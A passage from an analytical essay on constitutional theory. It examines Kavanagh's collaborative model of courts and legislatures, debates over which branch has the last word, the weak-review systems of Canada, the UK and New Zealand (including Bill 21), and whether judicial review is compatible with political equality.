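Written rules give each branch its powers but leave much room for misusing those powers. A legislature could cut the courts' budget after every unwelcome ruling, and judges could strike down every statute they would have voted against. Kavanagh argues that unwritten norms usually prevent this. Officials accept these norms as binding although no court enforces them. The most important is comity, the respect that one branch owes to the decisions and role of another. Lane explains that, for Kavanagh, comity involves both self-restraint and active support. For instance, ministers avoid commenting on cases before the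 courts, and judges leave room for ongoing parliamentary debate.

Kavanagh's best evidence concerns declarations of incompatibility, which Parliament may lawfully ignore. She read the parliamentary debates that followed such declarations and, according to Lane, found that politicians consistently accepted the courts' findings and sometimes welcomed them. She thinks a convention of complying is emerging. The hardest case for her is the ban on prisoners voting, which a Scottish court declared incompatible with rights in 2007 and Parliament left in the statute book for more than a decade. She argues that even the politicians who resisted felt some obligation to comply.

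Kavanagh defends resting a constitution on unwritten norms of good conduct, despite the apparent risk, by drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that a legal system exists only as long as its officials accept its basic rules. A written constitution, too, has force only if officials treat it as binding. Writing the norms down would also be difficult. Kavanagh (2013) had already considered whether a written British constitution should include a principle of institutional self-restraint, and concluded that codifying one would be problematic. One apparent difficulty is that if a clause required each branch to use its powers with restraint, some body would have to enforce it, and that body would need restraint of its own.

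She prefers what she calls constitutional "slowdown" to "showdown". Political actors should take their proposals through the full lawmaking process and accept the delay, even when it holds up a good policy, because they need assurance that their opponents will do the same.

### Three marks of collaboration

Conflict can still occur in a partnership, and people can also cooperate by accident, so Kavanagh needs some way to tell when the branches really are working together. She names three marks of collaboration:

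1. mutual responsiveness
2. mutual respect and support
3. commitment to the joint enterprise.

Kavanagh takes these conditions from Michael Bratman, an American philosopher who asked how acting together differs from acting side by side. In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), he discusses two people singing a duet. Each listens and adjusts to the other, each is committed to their singing it together (perhaps for different reasons), and each is prepared to help if the other loses her place. If two singers kept perfect time but each secretly hoped the other would stumble, Bratman would not count their duet as shared cooperative activity, because they would lack the commitment to support each other. Kavanagh adds respect to his condition of support, which makes sense for partners who did not choose each other and may dislike each other.

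For the spending cap, responsiveness would require the judges to find out why the legislators wanted a cap and what they said about free speech. If the court then strikes the cap down because it shuts out challengers, the legislators should address that problem when they draft a new one. They need not agree with the ruling, but they would be unresponsive if they passed the same cap again without giving reasons.

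To respect and support each other, the branches must do more than be polite. A judge who rules against the cap can explain what sort of cap would be lawful, so that legislators don't have to guess. A legislator may say publicly that the ruling is wrong, but she should also comply with it and oppose attempts to strip the court of its jurisdiction. Legislators can also fail to support judges before a case begins, by voting for a cap they believe is unconstitutional, taking the credit and leaving the judges to take the blame for striking it down.

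The joint enterprise is just government under the constitution. A legislator committed to it considers for herself whether the cap respects free speech, rather than leaving the question to the court, and whether she would accept the same rule if her opponents were in power. A judge's commitment may lead her not to defer. Kavanagh holds that judges owe respect to the legislature but owe their final loyalty to the constitution, so a judge who upholds a cap she believes is plainly unconstitutional, merely to avoid conflict, also fails as a partner.

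None of this requires consensus. Judges and legislators may disagree about campaign money for decades and still show all three marks. The partners do not have to be equal either. Kavanagh thinks a partnership is often worth having because its members can do different things. Still, she describes the relation between the branches as "heterarchical", meaning that none of them is in charge of the others. Lane points out that this looks odd in Britain, where Parliament has the legal power to overturn any ruling. He takes her to mean that Parliament should not treat the courts as its subordinates, and mostly does not. This reading is reasonable, and it makes her claim depend almost entirely on how the branches behave.

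Bratman built his account for small groups whose members each intend that they do something together. A legislature with 500 members has no single intention, and half of its members may leave at the next election. The marks therefore have to apply to individual officials in their roles, which makes the marks usable but also means that a few determined officials can do a lot of damage.

### Calibrated review and the *Nicklinson* case

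Judges who respect the legislature still have to decide cases. Kavanagh proposes "calibrated" review, in which judges adjust how closely they examine a law, and how they respond to it, according to the relative competence, expertise and legitimacy of the branches on the matter. A judge has to ask both whether the law violates a right and how far it is her place to say so.

Several factors can lead a judge to defer to the legislature. Hickey lists some that Kavanagh takes from British cases: whether legislators considered the rights at issue carefully, whether the debate represented all opposing views, and whether the government did research and consulted the groups affected. By these criteria, judges should give a good deal of deference to the statute that followed the 1966 Commons debate on abortion that Waldron admired, and very little to a cap on campaign spending that a government pushed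 through overnight.

One of her main examples is *Nicklinson*, a case about assisted dying. A stroke in 2005 left Tony Nicklinson almost completely paralysed. He wanted to end his life but needed help, and the Suicide Act 1961 makes giving such help a crime. He asked the courts to find that this blanket ban violated his right to respect for his private life. The High Court rejected his claim in August 2012. He refused food and died within a week, and his widow continued the case.

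The UK Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 2014 by seven votes to two. Some of the seven thought the question was one for Parliament. Others were open to declaring the ban incompatible with rights, but not yet, partly because Parliament was about to debate assisted dying. They warned that a later claimant might succeed if Parliament failed to deal with the problem. One judge also listed 18 criteria that a new statute might set for a High Court judge deciding whether a person could have help to die.

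Kavanagh approves of most of this. She thinks the judges gave Parliament room to decide while making sure it could not forget the question, and she calls their answer a "no for now". She also likes the general suggestions some of them made about a better law, a practice she calls "judge as nudge". But she thinks the list of 18 criteria went too far because it came close to drafting the statute.

Parliament debated the question in September 2015, and the House of Commons voted by 330 to 118 against a bill to allow assisted dying for the terminally ill. The bill would not have helped someone in Nicklinson's position, since he was not dying. Noel Conway, who had motor neurone disease, then brought a new challenge. The lower courts rejected it, and in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, so the judges' warning did not lead to a declaration.

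In *Nicklinson*, the judges who held back did so more by putting off a possible declaration of incompatibility than by scrutinising the ban on assisted suicide less closely. A declaration would have left the ban in force, so their caution suggests that they expected one to put real pressure on Parliament to act. This supports Kavanagh's view that so-called weak review is stronger in practice than it looks on paper.

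Kyritsis's objection to Klatt, that case-by-case scrutiny leaves legislators guessing, applies here too. Kavanagh has a partial answer, because legislators control some of the factors. They can hold a proper debate and consult the people affected before they vote. But they may learn to stage a debate for the court's benefit.

### Does the judge's own morality return?

Hickey thinks Kavanagh has not moved as far from Dworkin as she believes, a charge he calls "Justice, not Legitimacy". Like Waldron, he thinks an institution must justify its decisions to people who believe them wrong, and that it cannot do so by saying it tends to reach just results. Yet Kavanagh makes "just government" the goal of the whole enterprise. In a 2003 reply to Waldron, she wrote that the justice of outcomes is the fundamental criterion for judging political institutions. She also cites with approval Sager's inspector,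 whose task is to identify the fundamentals of political justice in the constitutional regime and measure statutes against them.

Hickey also distinguishes restraint from constraint. A judge shows restraint when she chooses to hold back out of respect for Parliament, which she can stop doing whenever she likes, and is under a constraint when the constitution's text and structure oblige her to hold back. Hickey thinks Kavanagh's calibrating factors are mostly restraints, because they do not come from any particular constitution. *Nicklinson* troubles him for a related reason. He finds it strange for a court to tell a claimant whose right has been violated that the next person might win. He would prefer judges to rely on what the legal scholar Herbert Wechsler called neutral principles, which are reasons that reach beyond the result in the case at hand.

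Hickey anticipates her reply that she pays close attention to judicial procedure, regards settling disputes as the main work of courts, and requires judges to stay within existing legal structures. He largely concedes these points, and he thinks her judge is more modest and more bound by law than Dixon's. It also helps her case that Sager's inspector looks for fundamentals already prominent and enduring in the constitutional regime, which is a narrower standard than whatever the judge happens to think just.

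This helps less with the spending cap. A car inspector works from a specification, but in that dispute each side can claim that an enduring principle, free speech or political equality, is the specification. The judge has to choose, and her moral judgment will influence the choice. So Hickey is right that moral judgment returns, but Kavanagh never promised to remove it, and wants judges to act on it less often and with more attention to what others have decided. Hickey's complaint about justice also counts more against Kavanagh's version of shared authority than against the idea itself. Kyritsis makes legitimacy his test, and Hickey names him among the defenders of courts who take it seriously.

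### When one side will not collaborate

Other critics accept the ideal but worry about where it applies. In *Collaborative and Abusive Constitutionalism*, written for a symposium on the book at the legal blog Balkinization, Stephen Gardbaum (2024) observes that Kavanagh assumes three independent branches and asks how they should behave. But governments that are dismantling a democracy typically begin by destroying the independence of courts and legislatures, so protecting that independence may have to come first. Appeals to comity do not move such governments, and Gardbaum suggests that "collaboration" may then regain its older meaning of working with the enemy. He asks what makes an appeal to the norms succeed, and whether arrangements such as life tenure for judges help or hinder.

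Gardbaum adds that Kavanagh largely overlooks political parties. Where one party controls both the executive and the legislature, the two may cooperate smoothly without checking each other at all. Often the real check on a prime minister is the fear of losing the support of her own party's members. This gap matters because smooth relations between branches can mean either that they are working well together or that one party has captured both. Kavanagh's book lists parties as a subject for further research.

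In *Imagining America's Collaborative Constitution* (2024), her reply to the symposium, Kavanagh agrees that some designs make collaboration easier, but she warns against expecting much from design alone. She cites Wojciech Sadurski, a scholar of Poland's constitutional breakdown, who found that even a well-made constitution can do very little once authoritarian leaders take over. Those in power must also be willing to follow the rules.

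That is probably true, but it does not tell a judge what to do when they are unwilling. All three marks describe a relationship that needs both sides to take part, as Bratman's duet needs both singers. If a government is filling the court with loyalists, a judge who defers to it out of comity may be helping it. Kavanagh says that politicians who try to discredit the courts or take away their jurisdiction have violated the norms of the partnership. This gives citizens grounds to blame such politicians, and perhaps gives judges a reason to scrutinise their laws more closely, but it does not explain what the remaining partners should do.

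In *The Preconditions for Collaborative Constitutionalism*, Lawrence Solum (2024) makes a similar point about the United States, where nobody has abolished the branches' independence but the norms between them have weakened. He describes the spread of constitutional hardball, in which politicians use their legal powers to the limit and ignore the customs that used to restrain them. Senate Republicans broke no written rule when they refused to hold a vote on Merrick Garland, President Obama's Supreme Court nominee. Democrats later spoke of a stolen seat, while Republicans had their own grievances dating back to the defeat of Robert Bork's nomination in 1987.

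Solum draws on the theory of the second best, according to which a step towards an ideal can make things worse if the ideal is out of reach. Suppose that one party fills every vacancy on the court by any legal means, while the other holds back out of comity. The second party's restraint mostly helps the first party win control of the court, without restoring the norm of comity.

Solum also thinks that some questions do not allow the compromise that collaboration needs. People on both sides of the abortion dispute may believe that something of supreme moral importance is at stake, and may feel obliged to break the norms to protect it. He imagines each side adding judges to the Supreme Court when it can, taking the number from 9 to 15 and then to 27. He would rather look to the original public meaning of the Constitution's text for a fixed limit on everyone.

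Kavanagh replies that she takes deep disagreement for granted. Polarisation makes collaboration harder but does not rule it out, and officials can sometimes work together even when the public is divided. In her study of Britain, she often found that politicians who quarrelled for the cameras cooperated in private. She also quotes American scholars, including Fallon and Sager, who describe their constitution as a shared undertaking, though she admits that quotations do not prove that it is one. She thinks the need for collaboration has never been more urgent.

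The reply shows that collaboration may be possible in a polarised country, but it does not answer the argument from the second best, which is about whether one side should keep to the norms when the other does not. *Nicklinson* partly supports Kavanagh on Solum's last point. Assisted dying involves the sanctity of life as much as abortion does, yet the judges waited for Parliament, Parliament voted, and the losing side did not try to pack the court. But the judges had left the ban in place, so nobody in Parliament had to accept a ruling they found intolerable.

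## If authority is shared, who has the last word?

Comity works best when one branch is willing to wait, as the judges in *Nicklinson* were. Sometimes neither the court nor the legislature will wait, both have considered the question, and they still disagree, so one of them has to prevail. Critics of shared authority think that whichever prevails was in charge all along.

Waldron writes that, short of an endless chain of appeals, "there will always be some person or institution whose decision ..." He was answering the objection that a majority deciding about rights is a judge in its own cause, and he pointed out that a court with the last word also rules on its own view. His point is also a problem for Kyritsis and Kavanagh, who call courts and legislatures partners. If five judges can refuse to apply the spending cap and nobody can set their ruling aside, they seem to rank above the 300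 legislators.

Waldron does not object to someone having the last word, as long as elected legislators have it. Defenders of shared authority therefore have to show either that nobody has the last word or that having it does not put a court above a legislature.

### What does a final decision settle?

Waldron's sentence is true of each individual dispute, but different institutions can end different disputes. A court might have the final say on whether the candidate pays her fine, while the legislature has the final say on the rules for the next election. One institution ranks above the other only if it prevails whenever the two clash over the same question. That is roughly what happens under strong review with no override when they disagree about whether a statute violates rights, so the objection does hold for some constitutions.

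Kavanagh doubts that we should look for a last word, because on her account the branches contribute at different stages. In the example, if the court strikes down the 10,000-dollar cap, legislators can raise it to 50,000, pay for every candidate's leaflets out of public funds, or leave campaign money alone. The judges can't make that choice for them, so legislators have a real share in the decision. But if they think that free speech, properly understood, permits a 10,000-dollar cap, the court has overruled them on that point.

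In *Neither Dialogue nor Last Word*, the Brazilian constitutional scholar Conrado Hübner Mendes (2009) accepts that something has to close each round of decision and that it matters who closes it. But he argues that every last word is provisional, because another round can always begin. Suppose the legislature passes the cap in 2030 and the court strikes it down in 2032. In 2034 the legislature passes a higher cap with better evidence, and in 2036 a court with two new judges upholds it, so neither institution has simply commanded the other.

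The elections held between the first ruling and the second cap still had no spending limit, and nobody can rerun them. For a challenger who lost one of them to a much richer opponent, the ruling was in effect final. Legislators also need time, a new bill and a new majority to reopen the question, while the judges only have to keep their earlier view. Hübner Mendes's argument is most useful if we treat finality as a matter of degree, and ask how long a decision lasts and how hard it is to reopen.

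Kyritsis's account suggests a different answer, based on independence. He holds that courts can have strong review and still be subsidiary to the legislature, so in his view having the final say does not make a court superior. An auditor can likewise refuse to sign a company's accounts without running the company. A check is worth little if the people being checked can cancel it at will. If the legislators could restore the 10,000-dollar cap the next morning by the same 300 votes, challengers would be no safer than before.

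This argument is persuasive for the 10,000-dollar cap, where sitting members are protecting their own seats. It is much less persuasive for the 200,000-dollar cap, where a final ruling would mostly replace one reasonable reading of free speech with another. Under strong review, the court decides which kind of case a given cap is, so Waldron's point about ruling on one's own view applies again. Judges can also be independent without having the legally final word, as long as legislators cannot dismiss them or dictate the result of the candidate's case. British judges have that protection, although Parliament may lawfully ignore their findings about its statutes.

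### Dialogue, and how to count it

Other defenders of review accept that a ruling binds, but point out that the legislature can nearly always respond. Peter Hogg and Allison Bushell (1997) supported this argument with figures in *The Charter Dialogue Between Courts and Legislatures*. They studied the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which became part of Canada's constitution in 1982. In their view, courts and legislatures are in dialogue whenever a legislature can reverse, modify or avoid a court's decision.

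Hogg and Bushell collected 65 cases in which courts had struck down legislation under the Charter, and looked at what the legislatures did next. The legislatures responded in about four-fifths of the cases. In about two-thirds of them the legislature amended the law, usually with small changes that kept its original purpose. Hogg and Bushell concluded that a Charter ruling usually opens a public discussion and seldom prevents a legislature from getting what it wanted.

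This is possible largely because the Charter permits reasonable limits on rights. When a court strikes down a law, it often accepts the law's aim and objects only that the law restricts a right more than necessary, so the legislature can pass a milder version. In 1995, for example, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a broad ban on tobacco advertising. Parliament passed a narrower ban in 1997, and the court upheld it in 2007.

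Christopher Manfredi and James Kelly (1999) counted the cases again in *Six Degrees of Dialogue* and found genuine dialogue in only about a third of them. They disagreed with Hogg and Bushell mainly over what to count. A legislature that repeals the offending section, or rewrites it as the court specified, has responded without obviously arguing back.

After a ruling against the 10,000-dollar spending cap, legislators might repeal it, raise it to a figure the judges had hinted at, or pass it again with a fuller defence. Hogg and Bushell would record a response each time, but only the legislators who pass the cap again are defending their own reading of free speech against the judges'. We should also expect a high rate of amendment under judicial supremacy if legislators changed their statutes whenever judges told them to. The 1997 figures are therefore good evidence that rulings seldom end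 a policy, but weak evidence about whose view of rights prevails.

Kavanagh objects to the metaphor of dialogue itself in *The Lure and the Limits of Dialogue* (2016). People in a conversation are free to ignore each other's opinions, but a court's refusal to apply a statute is binding, and the candidate and the officials who fined her must obey it. Kavanagh's criticism is fair, but the collaboration she prefers still leaves open who has the last word, since collaborators can also reach a point where one of them has to give way.

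### Three ways to leave the legislature an answer

The law in Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand lets the legislature keep a statute that judges have found to violate rights. The three countries differ in what happens if the legislature does nothing.

| | Canada | United Kingdom | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a court may do | Refuse to apply the statute | Declare it incompatible with rights | Declare it inconsistent with rights |
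| How the legislature keeps the statute | It passes an override, which lasts up to five years and is renewable | It leaves the statute alone | It leaves the statute alone |
| If the legislature does nothing | The statute is a dead letter | The statute stays in force | The statute stays in force, but a minister must respond |

In Canada, legislators need a majority to restore their cap, whereas in the other two countries the cap stays in place unless those who want to change it win a majority.

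British courts made 63 declarations of incompatibility between October 2000 and the end of July 2025, according to the latest official figures, in the Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025). Higher courts overturned 13, and in another five cases Parliament had already amended the law by the time of the declaration. The other 45 called for a response. The government or Parliament has resolved 28 of these, 27 of them by changing legislation. Of the 17 still unresolved, four are open to appeal, the government proposes to settle six by a fast-track order, and it is still considering seven.

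The figures support Kavanagh's view that a convention of complying is emerging, since the ministry has no category for declarations that Parliament has considered and finally rejected. But they have two weaknesses as evidence. A government unwilling to comply can leave a declaration under consideration for years, and one from May 2021 was still under consideration in the latest count. The unresolved declarations also come from only a few disputes. Nine of the 17 arose from one set of challenges by Martina Dillon and others to a 2023 statute on killings and other crimes during the conflict in Northern Ireland.

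New Zealand's courts developed the power to make declarations of inconsistency themselves. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld, by three votes to two, a declaration that a ban on voting by all sentenced prisoners was inconsistent with the country's Bill of Rights Act (Geddis, 2018, *New Zealand's Supreme Court Considers Prisoner Voting*). At the time, nobody had to tell Parliament about such a ruling. A 2022 statute now requires the Attorney-General to notify the House within six sitting days after a declaration becomes final, and gives the responsible minister six months from then to present the government's response (Scoop, *New Zealand Bill Of Rights (Declarations Of Inconsistency) Amendment Bill*).

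In November 2022, New Zealand's Supreme Court declared that the minimum voting age of 18 was unjustified age discrimination. A majority of a parliamentary committee recommended lowering the age to 16 for local elections and looking into the same change for parliamentary ones. *Government Response to Declaration of Inconsistency* accepted that the inconsistency should be removed as far as possible. But lowering the age for parliamentary elections needed the votes of 75 per cent of the House or a majority in a referendum, and there was not enough support. The government promised a bill on local elections and left the parliamentary voting age to a future Parliament. The House took up the bill in August 2023 (Parliament TV, 2023), but the new government dropped it after the election that followed.

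So the declaration got a prompt, reasoned answer, and the voting age is still 18. Whether that is a success depends on what the procedure is for, because it ensures that legislators respond in public, which is most of what dialogue requires, but doesn't make them much more likely to agree. The court has also begun to give legislators more to respond to. The Lawyer Mag's *Supreme Court rules on detention laws' clash with Bill of Rights* reports that, in a 2025 case about detaining people after they have served their sentences, the court chose detailed declarations over the more limited ones the Attorney-General wanted.

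### One question in three countries

Courts in all three countries have objected to bans on prisoners voting, which makes it easier to compare the arrangements.

Canada's Supreme Court struck down a total ban on voting by prisoners in 1993. By then Parliament had replaced it with a ban on those serving two years or more, and in *Sauvé v. Canada* (2002) the court struck that down too, by five votes to four. The dissenters would have deferred to Parliament's second attempt. The majority answered that dialogue between courts and legislatures does not mean a legislature may just keep trying. Parliament could not override the ruling, because the notwithstanding clause does not cover the right to vote, so the court's view prevailed.

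In Britain the statutory ban on prisoners voting outlasted the 2007 declaration. The government eventually allowed some prisoners on temporary release to vote, mainly by changing official guidance. The Ministry of Justice now lists the declaration as addressed by "various measures", and it is the only declaration in that category. The European Court of Human Rights was also pressing for change, so this small concession was not a response to the declaration alone.

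In 2020 New Zealand's Parliament gave the vote back to prisoners serving less than three years. Five years later a new majority took it away again. The Attorney-General reports to the House on whether bills are consistent with the Bill of Rights Act, and had told it that a total ban was inconsistent, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Why imposing voting ban on prisoners is flawed*. The ban came into force on 20 December 2025 (International IDEA, 2025).

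Hübner Mendes's picture of provisional rounds fits New Zealand well, but in Canada the rounds ended after 2002. The Canadian court could in theory overrule itself, and the country could amend its constitution, but a legislator who still wanted the ban would have had little reason to try. Whether the last word is provisional seems to depend more on the legal arrangement than on the nature of constitutional argument.

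### Canada's override and Bill 21

Section 33 of Canada's Charter, usually called the notwithstanding clause, lets legislators override certain rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of religion, the legal rights of accused people, and equality. An override lasts five years, and an election has to fall within that time, so voters can judge the legislators who used it.

Legislatures used the notwithstanding clause only a few times between the late 1980s and 2018, but Quebec, Ontario, Alberta and Saskatchewan have all used it since. *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026) lists laws that stop education workers from striking, restrict gender-affirming health care for young people, and require parents' consent before schools use a pupil's preferred pronouns. Waldron classed Canada with the strong-review countries because the override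 was rare, and that reason is weaker now than it was in 2006.

Quebec's Bill 21, passed in 2019, forbids certain public-sector workers to wear religious symbols on the job. The legislature included the override from the start, before any court had considered the law. On 27 November 2026, six of the seven Supreme Court of Canada judges who decided the case held that Quebec had used the override validly, according to the court's summary of *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a valid override needs no pressing objective, earlier court ruling or other justification. He held that section 33 leaves legislatures to judge the merits of using it, as quoted in CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026).

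All seven judges ruled against Quebec on one point. They held that the law's ban on face coverings could not apply to members of the province's legislature, because it violated the democratic rights in section 3 of the Charter, which the override does not cover. Three of them would also have struck down the law under a guarantee of sex equality, which they thought the override did not cover either.

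Four of the seven judges thought a court may still declare that a law violates rights when the override keeps it in force. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis wrote that citizens learn from such declarations how their representatives have chosen to override rights, which could help them decide how to vote. The court issued no declaration about Bill 21, although three judges would have declared that it unjustifiably infringes freedom of religion, freedom of expression and equality.

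This part of the ruling may not last. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, points out that three of the four judges who accepted declarations would have struck the law down on other grounds, so only Justice Nicholas Kasirer directly faced the question. One of the four, Justice Sheilah Martin, left the court three days after the judgment. In March 2027 the court will hear an appeal about Saskatchewan's pronoun law, mostly on this issue. Hartery expects nine judges to sit. Three of them have not yet given a view, and either side needs two of those three for a majority.

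If declarations survive, Canada's legislatures will be able to keep a statute in force even after a court declares that it violates rights. This is close to the British arrangement, except that a Canadian legislature has to vote for the override and renew it every five years.

The outcome of a Canadian dispute over campaign money depended on the override's limits. Ontario restricted what unions and other outside groups could spend on political advertising in the year before an election. In 2021 a judge struck the restriction down as a violation of free expression, and within days the legislature used the override to pass it again. The groups went back to court and relied on the right to vote, which the override does not cover. In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Working Families Coalition* (2025), the Supreme Court struck the restriction down by five votes to four.

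Ontario's legislature could override the right to free expression, but it still lost in court because the judges relied on the right to vote, which it could not override. When a law arguably violates two rights and the override covers only one, the judges' choice between them decides whether the legislature can override their ruling. Legislators have an interest in the rules of their own election, which is a good reason to exclude the right to vote from the override. But the Ontario case supports Waldron's suspicion that a legislature's power to answer the court may last only as long as the court allows.

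### Why a power to answer may go unused

When critics said that the override was used too rarely to matter, the legal scholar Jeffrey Goldsworthy replied that voters are entitled to prefer that their legislators not use it. Waldron thinks the real problem is what a legislature has to declare to use it. The 300 legislators who voted for the spending cap believe in free speech and think it permits the cap. To save the cap under section 33, they would have to declare that it operates notwithstanding free speech, so they would seem to be rejecting the right when they reject only the judges' reading of it.

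Goldsworthy himself admits that this exposes legislators to the "politically lethal" charge of openly subverting rights. An opponent of the cap could quote the legislators' own declaration against them at the next election. Waldron adds that perhaps no form of words could avoid the difficulty, because a legislature is always somewhat vulnerable to what courts publicly announce about rights. If he is right, the problem extends beyond Canada. A British government that leaves a statute unchanged after a declaration of incompatibility also looks as if it has admitted a violation, though it may think the judges were wrong.

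Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, for example, takes Quebec's immediate use of the override in Bill 21 as an implicit acknowledgement that the law was unconstitutional. That may be right, but legislators who believed the law respected religious freedom, and expected the judges to disagree, would have had to use the same override wording.

Still, recent Canadian uses show that a government can sometimes survive the charge. Quebec has renewed its override for Bill 21 once. But when Ontario used the clause in 2022 to impose a contract on education workers and forbid them to strike, it repealed the law within two weeks, after unions threatened much wider strikes. The political damage from using the override probably depends at least as much on who is affected and how well they can fight back as on the wording.

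A legislature may also give way before any court rules, which leaves it no ruling to answer. In *Governing with Judges* (2000), a study of several European constitutional courts, the political scientist Alec Stone Sweet found that governments and their majorities trimmed bills in anticipation of the court's ruling, particularly where opposition politicians could refer a bill to it. When a court did annul a law, legislators often wrote its reasoning into the replacement. In 1982, for instance, the French Constitutional Council rejected the compensation terms in a statute nationalising banks and industrial companies, and the Socialist government passed a new version that paid the shareholders more.

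Waldron mentions speculation about the opposite effect in the United States, where legislators may take rights less seriously because they know a court is there as backup. He does not know how far this is true. Both effects could occur in the same country. A government that wants its bill to survive court review has a reason to trim it, while a legislator who only wants credit for voting for it does not.

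When a government anticipates how judges will rule, it can be hard to tell who decided the outcome. Suppose the government wants to cap campaign spending at 100,000 dollars, but its lawyers predict that the judges would reject any cap under 150,000. It proposes the higher figure, the legislature passes it, and nobody sues. A count like Hogg and Bushell's would miss this case because no court struck anything down. The legislature kept formal authority, the legal right to decide, but some of the real authority, the actual influence over the result, belonged to judges who never heard a case. The lawyers may also have been wrong, and if the judges would have accepted 100,000 dollars, the government dropped the lower cap even though neither the court nor the legislature had decided against it.

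## Does sharing authority meet the objection from political equality?

Whichever institution has the last word on the spending cap, a citizen who supported it may complain that her opinion counted for too little, since nine judges have far more say than she does. A partnership between courts and legislatures does not obviously help her, because they can share power without giving her any of it. Defenders of constitutional review offer four arguments that it is still compatible with her equal standing.

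### Judging the whole system

1. Political equality is a standard for a whole system of government.
2. A whole can have a quality that some of its parts lack.
3. Therefore, a system that includes an unelected court may still satisfy political equality.

The American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule sets out the general logic in *System Effects and the Constitution* (2009). A system effect occurs when a group has properties that its members do not have individually. One of his examples is Condorcet's paradox. Three voters can each rank three candidates consistently, yet one majority may prefer Ann to Ben, another Ben to Carl, and a third Carl to Ann. The group then has no consistent ranking. Vermeule argues that it is likewise a fallacy to assume that a constitutional order can be democratic only if each of its institutions is.

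*Second-Best Democracy* (Vermeule, 2006) describes two ways in which undemocratic institutions might add up to a fairly democratic system. One institution's bias may cancel another's, or undemocratic power may be spread so widely that no group holds it in every institution. As an example of the second, the United States Senate favours small states, the Electoral College favours groups with influence in closely contested states, and the Supreme Court's prestige benefits the legal elite. No group gains from all three, so each has to bargain with the others. Vermeule compares these groups to feudal lords, whose only real restraint was competition from other lords. He admits that both possibilities are speculative.

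The idea of cancelling biases works well for the 10,000-dollar cap, where judges can offset the legislators' interest in keeping their seats. It works less well for the 200,000-dollar cap, which does little to protect anyone's seat. Judges who intervene in that case have no obvious bias to offset and may add a bias of their own.

Waldron considers a version of this argument on which we should assess together all the ways citizens can take part in politics, including voting, lobbying and suing. He grants that this is fair as far as it goes, but answers that counting judicial review among these ways does not make it an equal form of participation, because it remains "undisciplined by the principles of political equality". Anyone may sue, but the result depends on persuading five judges, regardless of how many citizens agree. Similarly, if a club gives every member one vote but lets its secretary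 cancel the result, allowing all the members to write to the secretary does not restore their equal say.

In a variation on the argument, the court's power has a democratic origin. Vermeule (2013), in *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy*, discusses Johnson and Knight's view that democracy is best justified as a procedure for deciding which institutions should have which powers. On this view, citizens could decide democratically to leave some questions to a constitutional court. But they could also vote to hand power to a dictator, and the vote would not make the dictator's later decisions democratic. The argument is more convincing if citizens can take back the court's power by an ordinary vote, which strong review usually makes difficult.

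Vermeule's logic is sound, so critics cannot condemn a whole constitution merely because its judges are unelected. But his argument shows only that a court might make the system more equal, so a defender still has to identify the inequality that the court corrects.

### Do representatives have too much weight as well?

Kyritsis turns the objection against two of the people who make it, Waldron and the British political theorist Richard Bellamy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

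1. Constitutional review is said to violate political equality because it gives a few officials more voting weight than ordinary citizens.
2. Elected representatives also have more voting weight than ordinary citizens.
3. Therefore, if the objection condemns constitutional review, it condemns representative government too.

Few people want to abolish representative government, so Kyritsis concludes that the objection "suffers from overkill".

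Waldron can answer with his account of majority decision at two stages. Suppose the country has 50 million voters, in 500 districts of 100,000 each. A citizen has one vote in 100,000 when her district chooses its legislator, and the legislator then has one vote in 500 on the cap. The legislator has much more weight in that vote than the citizen, but holds it temporarily on behalf of the district, and every district has the same weight. Nobody can trace a judge's vote back to citizens in equal shares like this.

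Two rounds of majority voting may not closely approximate a single vote of the whole people. Lever, in *Democracy and Judicial Review* (2009), cites figures that the political scientist G. Bingham Powell compiled from 45 elections. A party or pre-election alliance won a clear majority of votes in only two, Australia in 1975 and France in 1981. In about a tenth of cases, the party with the most votes came second in seats. But Waldron asks only for reasonable fairness, and a country whose elections fall short of it can change its voting system, so Powell's figures support electoral reform more than they support giving judges power over statutes.

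In *Political representation as a regulative ideal* (2019), the legal theorist Donald Bello Hutt objects to the way Kyritsis compares the two institutions. Theories of representation distinguish a trustee, who uses her own judgment, from a proxy, who votes as her constituents wish. Bello Hutt argues that both are ideals for assessing political practice, and that Kyritsis overlooks this. If legislators have more freedom from their voters than Waldron's ideal allows, the practice may be at fault rather than the ideal. Similarly, widespread tax evasion does not show that people have no duty to pay tax.

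Kyritsis agrees that a practice does not justify itself, but he follows Dworkin in holding that a good interpretation must fit the practice as well as justify it. He considers legislators' freedom to use their own judgment a central and valuable feature of representation, so an interpretation that treats this freedom as a defect fits badly. Waldron and Bellamy could still call for radical reform in the name of their ideal, but that reform would remove much of representative government along with constitutional review. Kyritsis adds that whether a state may legitimately use force today depends partly on what its people have already decided, so even a better ideal cannot simply replace the existing arrangements.

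This rejoinder succeeds against anyone who thinks that no official may have more voting weight than an ordinary citizen, but Waldron accepts unequal weight when citizens confer it in equal shares and can take it back at the next election. If a legislator uses her own judgment and votes for the cap against her constituents' wishes, they can vote her out. Representative government meets both conditions and a court does not, so one can object to review on grounds of equality without objecting to legislatures. Kyritsis claims only to have weakened the objection. He says that a court needs a separate justification, which he finds in the independence of judges.

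### Review as a way to contest power

The next argument starts from non-domination:

1. People are free only if they share control over any power that can interfere with them.
2. Elections alone do not give each citizen enough control, because she cannot use them to challenge a particular decision.
3. Constitutional review allows her to make such a challenge.
4. Therefore, constitutional review can give citizens a fuller share of control over their government.

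The philosopher Philip Pettit, the leading theorist of non-domination, thinks that a republic needs "editorial" institutions to supplement the "authorial" work of elections, and he often gives constitutional review as an example (Hickey 2022, *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review*). In this analogy, voters are collectively the author, and a citizen who challenges a law is like an editor who queries a passage.

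The argument does not depend on judges knowing best. Hickey, who puts legitimacy before justice, borrows a comparison from the philosopher A. John Simmons. An insurance company may be efficient and generous, but that gives it no right to force you to become a customer. Similarly, a court could not gain authority over citizens just by giving good answers.

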